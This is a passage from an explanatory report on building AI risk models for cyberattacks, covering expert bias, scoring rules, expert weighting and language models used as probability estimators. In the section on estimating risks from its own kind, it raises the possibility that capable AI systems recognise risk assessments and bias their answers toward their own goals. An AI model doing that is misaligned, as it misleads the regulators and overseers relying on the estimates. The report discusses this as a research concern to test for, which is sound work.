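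This result favours using AI researchers for any node about what future systems will be able to do. It matters less for a model like that of Murray and colleagues, because their questions specify the system's capability and cover only what attackers could achieve with it. The laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues studied is closer to that kind of question, and there forecasters made the opposite error, expecting far too many novices to succeed. People can apparently underestimate how fast AI improves and also overestimate how much it helps a beginner in the laboratory. In a model with both kinds of node, the two errors would partly cancel out, so the total could look plausible even though both estimates were bad.

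Since both groups have weaknesses, modellers can pair them. In Murray and colleagues' procedure, the subject experts supply the numbers, and superforecasters question their reasons during the discussion. This uses the forecasters' general skill without requiring them to know how malicious software works. The experts also receive advice on forecasting and do simple calibration exercises. In the tournament, both groups gave estimates, which costs more but shows the modeller where the groups disagree.

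Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that good generalist forecasters could match specialists on some questions. They doubted that this holds for highly technical questions, such as how much a given AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack. Researchers could test this by asking both groups to predict the results of uplift studies for single steps. Forecasters might predict well how many criminals will attempt an attack but poorly whether the criminals' software will work. In that case, the modeller should use them only for the first question.

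## Experts with a stake in the answer

Many of the people who best understand current AI systems work for the companies that sell them. Others work for organisations that warn the public about AI, or have built a reputation by calling such warnings exaggerated. All of them may gain or lose from the probabilities they supply.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, call a bias motivational when someone's judgement of an event or choice is influenced by how desirable it is. The bias can be deliberate or unconscious. Suppose a security specialist at an AI company sees good evidence that its system raises the probability of a hospital's files being encrypted from 0.2 to 0.3. If she believes the evidence but reports 0.2 to protect the product's release, she is lying. She could also report 0.2 honestly, if her wish for a lower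 number led her to look harder for flaws in the evidence until she believed that figure.

Selection can distort a panel's average even when nobody lies or reasons badly, because the modeller may have recruited mostly people who already lean one way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme case. Before the event, held at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% in 2023. The questions differed in wording and answer format, and AI had advanced in between, but people who choose to attend such an event are clearly not a random sample. Researchers may be a skewed sample too, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may include too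 many people optimistic about the field's potential.

Motivation can also push estimates up. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe environmental risk analyses that deliberately use cautious estimates at every step. If a cautious expert raises the probability of each of the hospital model's three steps by a quarter, to 0.625, 0.5 and 0.25, expected harm nearly doubles, from $6 million to $11.7 million a year.

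### Measured effects in other fields

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Actual costs were 28% higher on average, and almost nine in ten projects cost more than forecast. The researchers concluded that promoters had misled the public on purpose, because honest forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. But unconscious optimism would produce the same pattern, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt note that people underestimate how long software projects take even without outside pressure.

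*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that studies of drugs and medical devices sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Some of that gap could arise because companies test products they have good reason to think will work.

Neither figure measures bias in elicited probabilities. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found only anecdotal evidence that experts skew their estimates to favour a preferred option. Modellers therefore have reason to expect some bias, but they don't know how much to correct for.

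### Reasons to answer high or low

Everyone with a stake in AI risk has reasons to err in either direction.

| Group | Reasons to estimate low | Reasons to estimate high |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff who own shares | Release a system on time, avoid regulation | Advertise the system's power, support rules that small rivals can't afford |
| Safety organisations and their funders | Keep the trust of companies that give them access | Show that their cause deserves money |
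| Public critics | Have called the dangers exaggerated | Have called the companies reckless |
| Officials | Attract investment, keep a national lead | Avoid blame for a disaster, win a larger budget |
| Risk modellers | Need data from developers | Gain work if governments require risk models |

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned a 10% to 25% chance of an AI catastrophe while continuing to develop the technology. These figures may be sincere, but they also make the companies' products sound very powerful. The same executives have good reason to give a low figure for a system their own company is about to release. Jackson and colleagues worry more about low figures, citing developers' strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to play down their systems' risks.

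An employee can also err in opposite directions at different nodes. In an earlier example, AI raised a step's probability from 25% to 60% for attackers who got past the safeguards, and half of them did, so the average was 42.5%. An employee who is proud of both the system and its safeguards might put the raised probability at 75% and the share of attackers who get past the safeguards at 30%. The average is then 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 40%, which is close to the original figure. But a modeller who raised all of the employee's answers to correct for bias toward her employer would make the 75% estimate worse.

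Funders can have a position too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, had organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. A funder can affect what evidence is available by choosing which surveys to pay for, even if it doesn't influence any answers.

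The modellers may also have a stake in the answer. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, sketch a system in which regulators require developers to model their risks and independent experts audit the results. SaferAI would be an obvious candidate for some of that work. This is a reason to have people without the same interest check its estimates, though it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high.

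### Estimates by type of employer

If employers strongly influenced estimates, researchers in industry and academia should give different ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median probability of human extinction was 5% in both groups. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the benefits, with a median probability of 12.75% that human-level AI would turn out "extremely good", compared with 10% among academics.

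*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared how computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals answered questions about AI progress. Of 408 comparisons between groups, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. If the comparisons were independent, 32 or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But the same people answered many of the questions, so the researchers reasonably consider the result close to chance. They also acknowledge that, with groups this small, they could have missed real differences.

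Neither survey comes close to showing that developers' staff are unbiased. "Industry" includes many people who own no part of a leading AI company. Murphy and colleagues asked about progress and adoption, and an employee has less reason to skew her answers on those topics than on the dangers of her company's next product. The medians could also be equal because two effects cancel out, such as better information raising employees' estimates and self-interest lowering them.

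Comparing experts by how much they know has the same problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about the question gave a median extinction probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek out the arguments, and a survey taken at one time can't show which.

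Researchers could get better evidence by giving employees of several AI companies the same description of a system, its test results and its safeguards, and telling a random half that their own employer built it and the other half that a rival did. If the employees believed the description, lower risk estimates for their own employer's system would point to loyalty or self-interest, because both halves would have the same facts.

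### Rewarding accurate probabilities

One way to discourage deliberate misstatement is to pay experts by a scoring rule, which turns a probability and an outcome into a score. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an expert believes that once an attack has reached a hospital's server, it has a 0.2 chance of ending in encrypted files, and the modeller will score her on the next such attack.

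| She reports | Score if files are encrypted | Score if not | Average score she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

If she believes the probability is b and reports p, her expected score is b(1 − b) + (p − b)². She controls only the second term, which is smallest when she reports b. Statisticians call such a rule proper. Scoring by the plain distance between p and the outcome o would not be proper, because she would then do best by answering 0 whenever b is below one half.

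Suppose the modeller pays her $1,000 minus $1,000 times her score. Reporting 0.1 instead of 0.2 costs her $10 on average. If she owns shares in an AI company and expects the lower figure to add $100 to their value, she gains by lying. Multiplying the payment by ten would raise the cost of that lie to $100, but she would still profit from a smaller lie. Reporting 0.15 would cost her $25 and earn her $50 if the gain is proportional.

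The penalty for lying almost disappears for rare events. An expert who believes a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance but reports 1 in 10,000 loses less than a tenth of a cent on average under the original payment. Under a logarithmic rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the same expert loses about $1.40 on a similar scale. That is still trivial, and 999 times out of 1,000 the lie scores slightly better than an honest report.

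Many outcomes also arrive too late to be useful for scoring experts' forecasts, or never arrive. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. An expert who says 30% today may not learn her score for 24 years. Some of the survey's near-term forecasts are also hard to score because they depend on later AI progress. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 to reach $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI can publish the total long before anyone knows whether progress was slow or rapid.

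Scoring rules do little about unconscious bias, because an expert who sincerely believes 0.2 already expects it to earn the best score. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend using hypothetical bets to counter this bias. Suppose the expert's median for the share of attacks that end in encryption is 0.2. The modeller asks whether she would rather win $100 if the true share is above 0.2 or if it is below. If she prefers "above", her median is too low, and the modeller raises it until the expert has no preference. They say most experts strongly prefer one bet at first and are easily persuaded to revise their median. The method doesn't require waiting for an outcome, but it doesn't prevent deliberate misreporting, since an expert can lie about which bet she prefers.

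### Scoring answers against one another

When an outcome will never be observed, a modeller can compare each expert's answer with those of the other experts, an approach known as peer prediction. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), the economist Drazen Prelec proposed asking each respondent for her own answer and a prediction of how the others will answer. She earns more points if her answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, and also earns points for predicting well.

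Suppose the question is whether an AI system would at least double the number of successful attacks on hospitals. Everyone predicts that 25% will say "yes", but 40% do. Those who answered "yes" each score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and those who answered "no" score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The method relies on people treating their own view as a sign of what others think. Someone who believes "yes" should expect more people to share that belief than someone who believes "no" would, so she should also expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. If everyone else answers honestly, she gets the best expected score by doing the same.

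Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same prior and differ only in what they have learned. AI risk panels are small, and their members often disagree about basic assumptions. In a panel of nine where the predicted share of yes answers is 25%, one person who switches from "no" to "yes" can raise the count from three to four, which doubles the score for "yes" from 0.29 to 0.58. Colleagues can also coordinate their answers. Outside incentives can outweigh the reward, as they can under the Brier score. Panelists may also earn a bonus for answers that reflect a bias most of them sincerely share.

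Murphy and colleagues used a simpler method for a question without a measurable answer. They asked what share of their panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The panel's later vote can settle the question, but the forecasters have to predict their colleagues' opinions. The researchers describe the average answer of 23% for "rapid" as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, and expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would give the same answer.

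### Disclosure, balance and leaving groups out

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the survey of 272 experts described in the previous section. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* discloses this and says that the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the data or their analysis. Two of the bank's staff joined the panel, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Two people who answered 100% instead of 10% would raise the average by about five percentage points for the risk with only 34 raters, and by about one point for the risk with 163. Nothing suggests that the bank's staff did this, but a few people with a stake in the answer could shift the average more when a risk has few raters.

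The survey's organisers argue that anonymous, pooled answers limit the influence of individual interests. Pooling cancels out the effects of opposing interests, but not of interests that most of the panel shares. Anonymity lets an employee contradict her employer safely, but it also removes the accountability that Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend for people who favour a particular option. Publishing each answer with the expert's type of employer, but not her name, is a reasonable compromise unless so few experts have that type of employer that colleagues can guess who she is.

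Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also recommend including experts with opposing views, but the modeller has to decide what counts as a balanced panel. If one camp says 0.1 and the other says 0.5, a panel with equal numbers from each averages 0.3, while a panel with three times as many from the first camp averages 0.2. Choosing the panel fairly does not make either average correct. Published reasons help more when they contain facts that others can check, such as how often security teams interrupt an attack. A motivated expert can also give reasons, but she may have looked only for those that support her answer.

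A leave-one-affiliation-out test measures how much the result depends on each group of experts. The modeller recalculates the result without one group's answers, then restores them and removes the next group's. In this invented example, nine experts estimate the probability of encryption with the AI system, and the other inputs come from the earlier table of baseline and uplift.

| Experts included | Average probability | Expected annual harm |
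|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.32 | $13.7 million |
| Without three developers' staff (average 0.20) | 0.38 | $16.2 million |
| Without three from safety organisations (average 0.45) | 0.25 | $10.8 million |
| Without three hospital security staff (average 0.30) | 0.33 | $14.0 million |

Estimated harm stays well above the $6 million baseline whichever group the modeller removes. The stronger claim that AI more than doubles the harm depends on the answers from experts at safety organisations. These experts may be biased or better informed. The test can't distinguish between the two, but the modeller now knows to examine their reasons first. Removing any three of the nine experts changes the result somewhat, so the modeller should compare the effect of removing each group with the effects of all 84 ways of removing three people. The test should also cover the whole model, because a group's errors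 at different nodes can offset one another.

The test has little power when a group is very small. Only nine participants in the 272-expert survey were known to work at leading AI companies. If those nine had averaged 5% on some risk and the other 218 participants with a recorded employer had averaged 22%, leaving out the nine would have raised the average by less than one percentage point. The test also can't detect a bias that every group shares, or show what people missing from the panel would have said.

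### Who sets the numbers and who checks them

When a developer builds the risk model for its own system, its staff also choose the experts, the wording and the layout. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought developers should still produce the first version, which outside evaluators could then challenge or extend using their own information. This division of work makes sense because developers know their systems best, but it makes the evaluators' task hard if a regulator has set a limit in advance.

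Suppose the regulator allows expected harm of up to $12 million a year and the developer's estimate is $13 million. Lowering the probability of the encryption step from 0.30 to 0.27 reduces the estimate to $11.7 million. No evaluator could call 0.27 wrong, so she would have to look at many such close judgements together and check whether they nearly always favour the developer.

The workshop participants wanted to stop organisations from auditing developers they had previously sold services to. Jackson and colleagues also propose research into assigning evaluators at random, so that a developer can't pick a lenient one. Random assignment would not help much if there were only a few evaluators and all of them hoped for other work from the same developers.

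Jackson and colleagues also favour tiered disclosure, in which the public sees a model's general findings and only trusted bodies see its detailed scenarios and probabilities. There is good reason to keep the details of a biological attack secret. But outsiders can't question the developer's decision to change a probability from 0.30 to 0.27 if they can't see the change, so the trusted bodies need people who have no stake in the release and enough time to go through the model node by node.

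## Language models as estimators

Human experts can take a month of part-time work to fill in one risk model, and some will have a stake in the answer. A language model can answer the same questions in minutes. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the ransomware study with five simulated experts running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Two rounds of estimates took 11 minutes and cost about $11.

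At that price, a modeller could fill in many more nodes and re-estimate them for every new AI system. Checking whether the estimates are good is much harder than producing them.

### From profile to estimate

Murray and colleagues designed their procedure to resemble a human elicitation. The modeller gives the language model the scenario, the baseline, a benchmark task that represents the AI system's capability, and an expert profile. One profile is a "red team operator", who runs simulated attacks on large companies and cares most about what works in practice. An earlier study had used 50 short profiles from many disciplines. To save money, Murray and colleagues used only five, which were more detailed and all in cybersecurity.

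For the encryption step of the hospital model, the language-model estimator would then:

1. Break the benchmark task into parts, judge how hard they are, and infer what else a system that solves it could do for an attacker.
2. Set a lowest and highest plausible probability and make a first estimate, starting from the baseline of 0.2.
3. Check that estimate for over- or underconfidence.
4. Work out what it would mean in practice. For example, 0.3 means that attackers encrypt the files in three of every ten attacks that reach the server, instead of two.
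5. Give a final estimate, a range and written reasons.

The modeller repeats this for the other profiles and averages the five estimates. Murray and colleagues tried a second round, but it did not noticeably change the quality of the estimates, so they used only one. A cybersecurity expert then looked through all the results for implausible values, though one reviewer could hardly examine each of the thousands of estimates closely.

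### Agreement with human experts

Three kinds of evidence could support a language model's probability estimates: agreement with human experts, internal coherence, and accuracy on questions with known answers. Good results on one don't guarantee good results on the others.

Murray and colleagues compared human experts' estimates for their ransomware model with those of the five profiles, run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. The experts' estimate of how much AI increases total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the language model's.

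Such a gap can easily arise because the risk model multiplies its inputs. If two inputs are each 70% lower, the result is lower by a factor of about 11.

The close match on probabilities overstates the agreement between the humans and the language model, because both started from the same baselines. Suppose a step has a baseline of 0.70, and human experts raise it to 0.77 for attackers with AI. A language model's estimate of 0.72 would be within 7% of theirs, but its uplift of 0.02 would be less than a third of their 0.07. Comparing the changes from the baseline would be a stricter test.

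Different language models can agree with different experts. Murray and colleagues found that their estimator resembled the more conservative experts. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the earlier pilot with language models. The pilot's two groups of experts had differed by 17 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.1's estimates came within 5 points of the less conservative group's. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were higher still, about 13 points from that group's.

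The two language models differed far more when Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study. These are the median estimates for an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark task:

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts a year (product of the two) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

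Opus 4.1's estimates imply 13 times as many attacks as the human experts' do, whereas those of Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, were mostly too low. A modeller therefore can't correct language models' estimates of quantities by a fixed factor. The written reasons don't show how to correct them either, because both panels cited the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and the capacity of ransomware organisations, and differed only on how much those limits restrict it.

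Disagreement with people does not show that language models are wrong. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) had five language models and 50 security and IT professionals rate a fictional supplier's risk from 0 to 10, based on its answers to 18 security questions. The language models consistently gave lower ratings than the professionals. Pinto and colleagues call this underestimation, but a fictional supplier's risk has no true value. The supplier's answers were mostly favourable, and the professionals may have rated the risk higher because experience had taught them to distrust such answers. That would be a good reason, but the higher ratings could also reflect professional caution.

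### A misread question

One of the largest gaps that Lorenz and Fritz found between human and model estimates came from the wording of a question. The experts' worksheet for the ransomware study stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000 on average. It then asked for the average ransom with AI. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five profiles on each language model started from 30% of that amount, or $165,000, which is the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. If a risk model multiplies an estimate based on $165,000 by the probability of payment, it counts the 30% twice.

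When Lorenz and Fritz specified that the question was about victims who pay, every profile's first estimate for the easiest task came within 6% of $550,000. The misreading alone makes an answer 70% too low, which is also the largest gap that Murray and colleagues report for their estimator. The match may be a coincidence, but it would be worth checking whether Sonnet 4.5 made the same mistake.

The second round made the error worse on Opus 4.1. The one profile that had interpreted the question correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after feedback that it was far above the others. In a human panel, the dissenter might have pointed out the misreading. Here, the feedback included only the fact that one expert's estimate was notably higher.

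Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the reasoning traces, the text a language model generates before its answer. The written reasons from Opus 4.1 contained only phrases like "modest increases" and omitted the starting figure, so an auditor who had only those reasons would have missed the error.

### Estimates that fall as capability rises

Murray and colleagues' estimator gave inconsistent answers for some nodes, with a lower uplift for a harder benchmark task. Two human experts had made the same mistake in the pilot. But in the ransomware study, the human panel's estimate of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty.

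The language model may have judged how relevant each task was to the attack, rather than what a system able to solve it could do. Murray and colleagues also suggest that their ranking of the tasks may be wrong and the model's judgement of difficulty better. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have led them to give steadily rising answers. Showing the language model all five tasks together would test that explanation and cost very little.

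For two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the risk model implied that the AI systems of 2025 reduced expected harm. This was partly because the estimator predicted that AI tools would mislead attackers or slow them down, and partly because of a fault in its ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those of the baseline.

An estimator who gives a narrow range can lower the mean even while raising the most likely value. In the earlier PERT example, the number of attempts a year had a mode of 50 but a mean of 70, because the range extended up to 200. Suppose the estimator thinks AI raises the most likely number to 55 but gives a range of only 40 to 70. The new mean is (40 + 4 × 55 + 70)/6 = 55, which is 21% lower than before, even though the most likely number rose by 10%.

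A modeller can avoid this by asking how much AI changes the baseline (for example, "10% more attempts") and applying the answer to the whole baseline distribution. The mean then rises from 70 to 77.

Human experts' estimates of total risk also had longer tails at higher capability levels, because nobody has yet seen what happens when criminals use such systems. The language model's estimates did not show this pattern, so its range is least trustworthy for the most capable systems.

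In one reassuring check of coherence, Murray and colleagues placed the same AI systems on both of their benchmarks and found that the estimator's two uplift values differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. However, an estimator that answered 30% to every question would also pass this check, with a difference of zero.

### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz tested how accurately the simulated experts could predict AI systems' scores on three hacking benchmarks. For Cybench, they took the scores of 20 systems, hid one at a time, and asked the experts to estimate it from the other 19 scores and descriptions of the systems. They used much the same method for BountyBench and for CyberGym, which has 1,507 software flaws to exploit.

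The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. Two of the three openly available language models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well, but the third, Llama-4 Maverick, was off by 11 points on Cybench. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

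These are good results, but the task is much easier than estimating a step in a real attack. One simulated expert estimated around 30% for GPT-4o, reasoning that it was weaker than a system that had scored 38% and stronger than one that had scored 22.5%. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the systems' names, the correlations fell to 0.30 or below. The test mainly shows that language models can rank named AI systems by strength. For a hospital attack, nobody has a list of 19 similar attacks with known success rates to interpolate between.

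Language models have also done well at forecasting public events. Lorenz and Fritz cite 2024 studies in which the models came close to the accuracy of human crowds when they looked up information before answering or when several models were combined. Today's systems are much stronger and probably forecast better. ForecastBench compares people's forecasts with those of AI systems, so it would be a natural place to test language models on AI risk. But Jackson and colleagues point out that such benchmarks have not yet included the technical questions that matter most for risk models.

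Language models that forecast public events well may not do as well on these nodes. A forecaster can look up recent news and past frequencies for an election, but neither exists for a crime committed with an AI system that nobody has built. The answers are also harder to score. If attackers encrypt the files in three of the next ten attacks that reach a server, that result has a 20% chance if the true rate is 0.2 and a 21% chance if it is 0.4, so it would barely help show which estimate is better. Forecasting yes-or-no events well is also no evidence of skill at estimating costs or numbers of attackers, where the language models disagreed most.

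Other researchers have used language models to supply priors for statistical models. *AutoElicit* (Capstick et al., 2024) did this for prediction tasks with few labelled examples, and reported a large improvement in predicting urinary tract infections. Experts could also improve the priors by describing their knowledge in ordinary language. Such tasks suit language models because data soon arrive to correct a bad prior, whereas a risk model for a rare catastrophe has to rely on its prior for much longer.

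*Had enough of experts?* (Selby et al., 2024) compared language models' priors with those of human experts on questions in psychology and neuroscience. For correlations between quantities, the models' priors differed greatly from the experts'. GPT-4's prior had a single symmetrical peak, while the other models put most of the probability near the two ends of the range. If the second shape described the probability that a step in an attack succeeds, it would mean that the step nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. GPT models also gave more confident priors than Llama-based ones, so the choice of model would affect how quickly new data change the result.

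A language model could also fill in all 243 rows of the large probability table discussed earlier, without interpolation. But a model that fails to keep five answers in order along one scale may well do worse with five parents. A modeller who tries this should at least check that changing one parent at a time moves the probabilities in the right direction.

### Leakage

A test of accuracy means little if the answers were in the language model's training data, a problem called leakage. BountyBench and CyberGym came out after the stated training cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but an early version of Cybench came out before them. Lorenz and Fritz therefore asked both models to state the Cybench scores from memory, without seeing other systems' results. GPT-5.1 was off by an average of 19 percentage points and Opus 4.1 by 13, about four and three times their errors in the main test. Counting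 only scores published after the cutoffs raised the main-test errors slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points. Memory therefore explains little of these two models' accuracy. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 came out after all three benchmarks, so their equally accurate estimates are weaker evidence.

Leakage also affects comparisons with human experts. Both studies' human estimates are now public, so the training data of newer language models may include them. If a newer model's estimates closely match the experts', memorization could be part of the reason. A fair comparison would require new human estimates that the researchers keep private until they have run the language model.

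Search tools can also leak answers. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) used New York City records from 2026 so that the data would postdate the language models' training, and gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite no search tools. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden retrieval on Google's servers.

### Five profiles of one language model

Five profiles running on one language model are not five independent experts. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that first-round estimates from different profiles on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same profile on the two language models differed by 4.8. In the second round, after feedback, the profiles on each language model were only 0.5 points apart, but the gap between the language models was still 4.4.

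The profiles seem to matter little. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialists in the pilot with five identical superforecasters, the average estimates moved by 3 points for GPT-5.1 and 2 for Opus 4.1. Selby and colleagues found that asking for experts in different subfields had no noticeable effect on the priors. Rewording the ransom question, however, changed the starting figure by a factor of more than three.

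Averaging doesn't remove errors that the profiles share. Using language models from two companies doesn't always help either, since four of the five profiles on both models misread the ransom question in the same way. Lorenz and Fritz advise modellers to judge uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the differences between language models, because the final spread within a panel is too narrow.

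### Estimating risks from its own kind

Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem that the estimator is the same kind of system as the one whose risks it estimates. A language model's estimates of what AI can do depend partly on its training data, which describe older systems. When Sonnet 4.5 estimated that AI tools would slow down a state's hackers, it may have been repeating a fair judgement of the tools of 2023 or 2024.

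A developer with a product to release could also train its language model, deliberately or not, to play down such risks. Jackson and colleagues worry too that more capable systems may recognise when people are using them to assess AI risk, and bias their answers to serve their own goals. They do not think this rules out language-model estimates, but want researchers to test the estimates and combine them with human oversight.

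A modeller could run the experiment proposed earlier for companies' employees on the language model instead. Each run can start without any memory of the others, so hundreds of repetitions would take little effort. The experiment would reveal a bias towards one company, but not a bias towards AI systems in general.

### Which nodes to delegate

The evidence best supports using language models to estimate step probabilities that have a well-documented baseline, for AI systems not far beyond those already in use. In two cybersecurity studies, language models' estimates of such probabilities were close to those of human panels. Language models are therefore a reasonable substitute when the modeller can't afford a panel, though neither study shows that the panels were right. In the hospital model, a language model could estimate the three step probabilities with AI, while people estimate the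 number of attempts and the harm per success.

People, rather than language models, should also estimate the nodes for much more capable systems and for scenarios without a baseline, such as the loss of control over an AI system. The studies either found large disagreements on these nodes or did not test them.

Language models can also help before a human elicitation begins. A modeller who had run the ransom question through one and read the reasoning traces would have found the ambiguity for a few dollars.

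When she delegates nodes to a language model, she should have human experts estimate a random sample of them without seeing the model's answers. If a fifth of the delegated estimates are badly off, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one.

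## Weighting experts by accuracy and allowing for shared information

The modeller must reduce several estimates for each node, whether from people or language models, to a single number. The simplest solution is equal weighting, an average that treats every expert as equally good. But experts differ a great deal. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered questions about their own fields. A standard statistical test would reject about three-quarters of these experts as poorly calibrated.

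The modeller can give more weight to experts who did better on questions with known answers. She should also consider how much their information overlaps, because nine experts who have read the same report may add little to what one of them would say.

### The classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model is the best-known way to weight experts by performance. It starts with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows (or soon will) and the experts don't. For the hospital model, a seed question might be, "Of the 200 hospitals in last month's unpublished survey, how many had tested their backups within the past year?" The expert gives three values for each question. She thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third.

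These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the scoring formulas. If N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ the expected share of answers in interval i, and sᵢ the actual share, then:

T = 2N × sum of sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

T is 0 if the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as T. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

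Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and her four intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 of the true values. Six of the ten values lie outside her 90% ranges, when she should expect one.

T = 20 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 6) = 15.0

Her calibration score is about 0.002. For a colleague whose true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1:

T = 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2) = 0.89

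The colleague scores about 0.83, the highest score possible with ten questions.

Someone who gives very wide ranges can also score fairly well. If all ten true values fall inside her ranges, five on each side of her middle values, she scores 0.55. The model therefore adds an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. The analyst takes a background range that covers every expert's values and the true answer, plus 10% at each end. If rᵢ is the fraction of this range that interval i takes up, then:

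information = sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

With a background range of 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 40 and 60 scores 0.56. If she had answered 30, 40 and 50, a range half as wide, she would have scored 1.15. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score, or zero if her calibration is below a cut-off. For each possible cut-off, the analyst scores the weighted panel on the seed questions as if it were another expert, then keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information. The cut-off also makes honest answers an expert's best strategy, though only over a long series of questions.

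| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 78% |
| Second | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 22% |
| Third | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0% |

The third expert has by far the highest information score, but calibration scores vary so much more that they determine the weights. Suppose the three experts put the probability of the hospital model's encryption step at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Equal weights give a probability of 0.33 and an expected harm of $10 million a year, while the performance weights give 0.22 and $6.7 million.

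### Do the weights work on new questions?

The first evidence for the classical model was weak in one respect, because its supporters tested the weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them. Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked the weighted panel's answer to the removed question. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the 14 studies Clemen examined. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur 21% of the time. Using the same method, Lin and Cheng then found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

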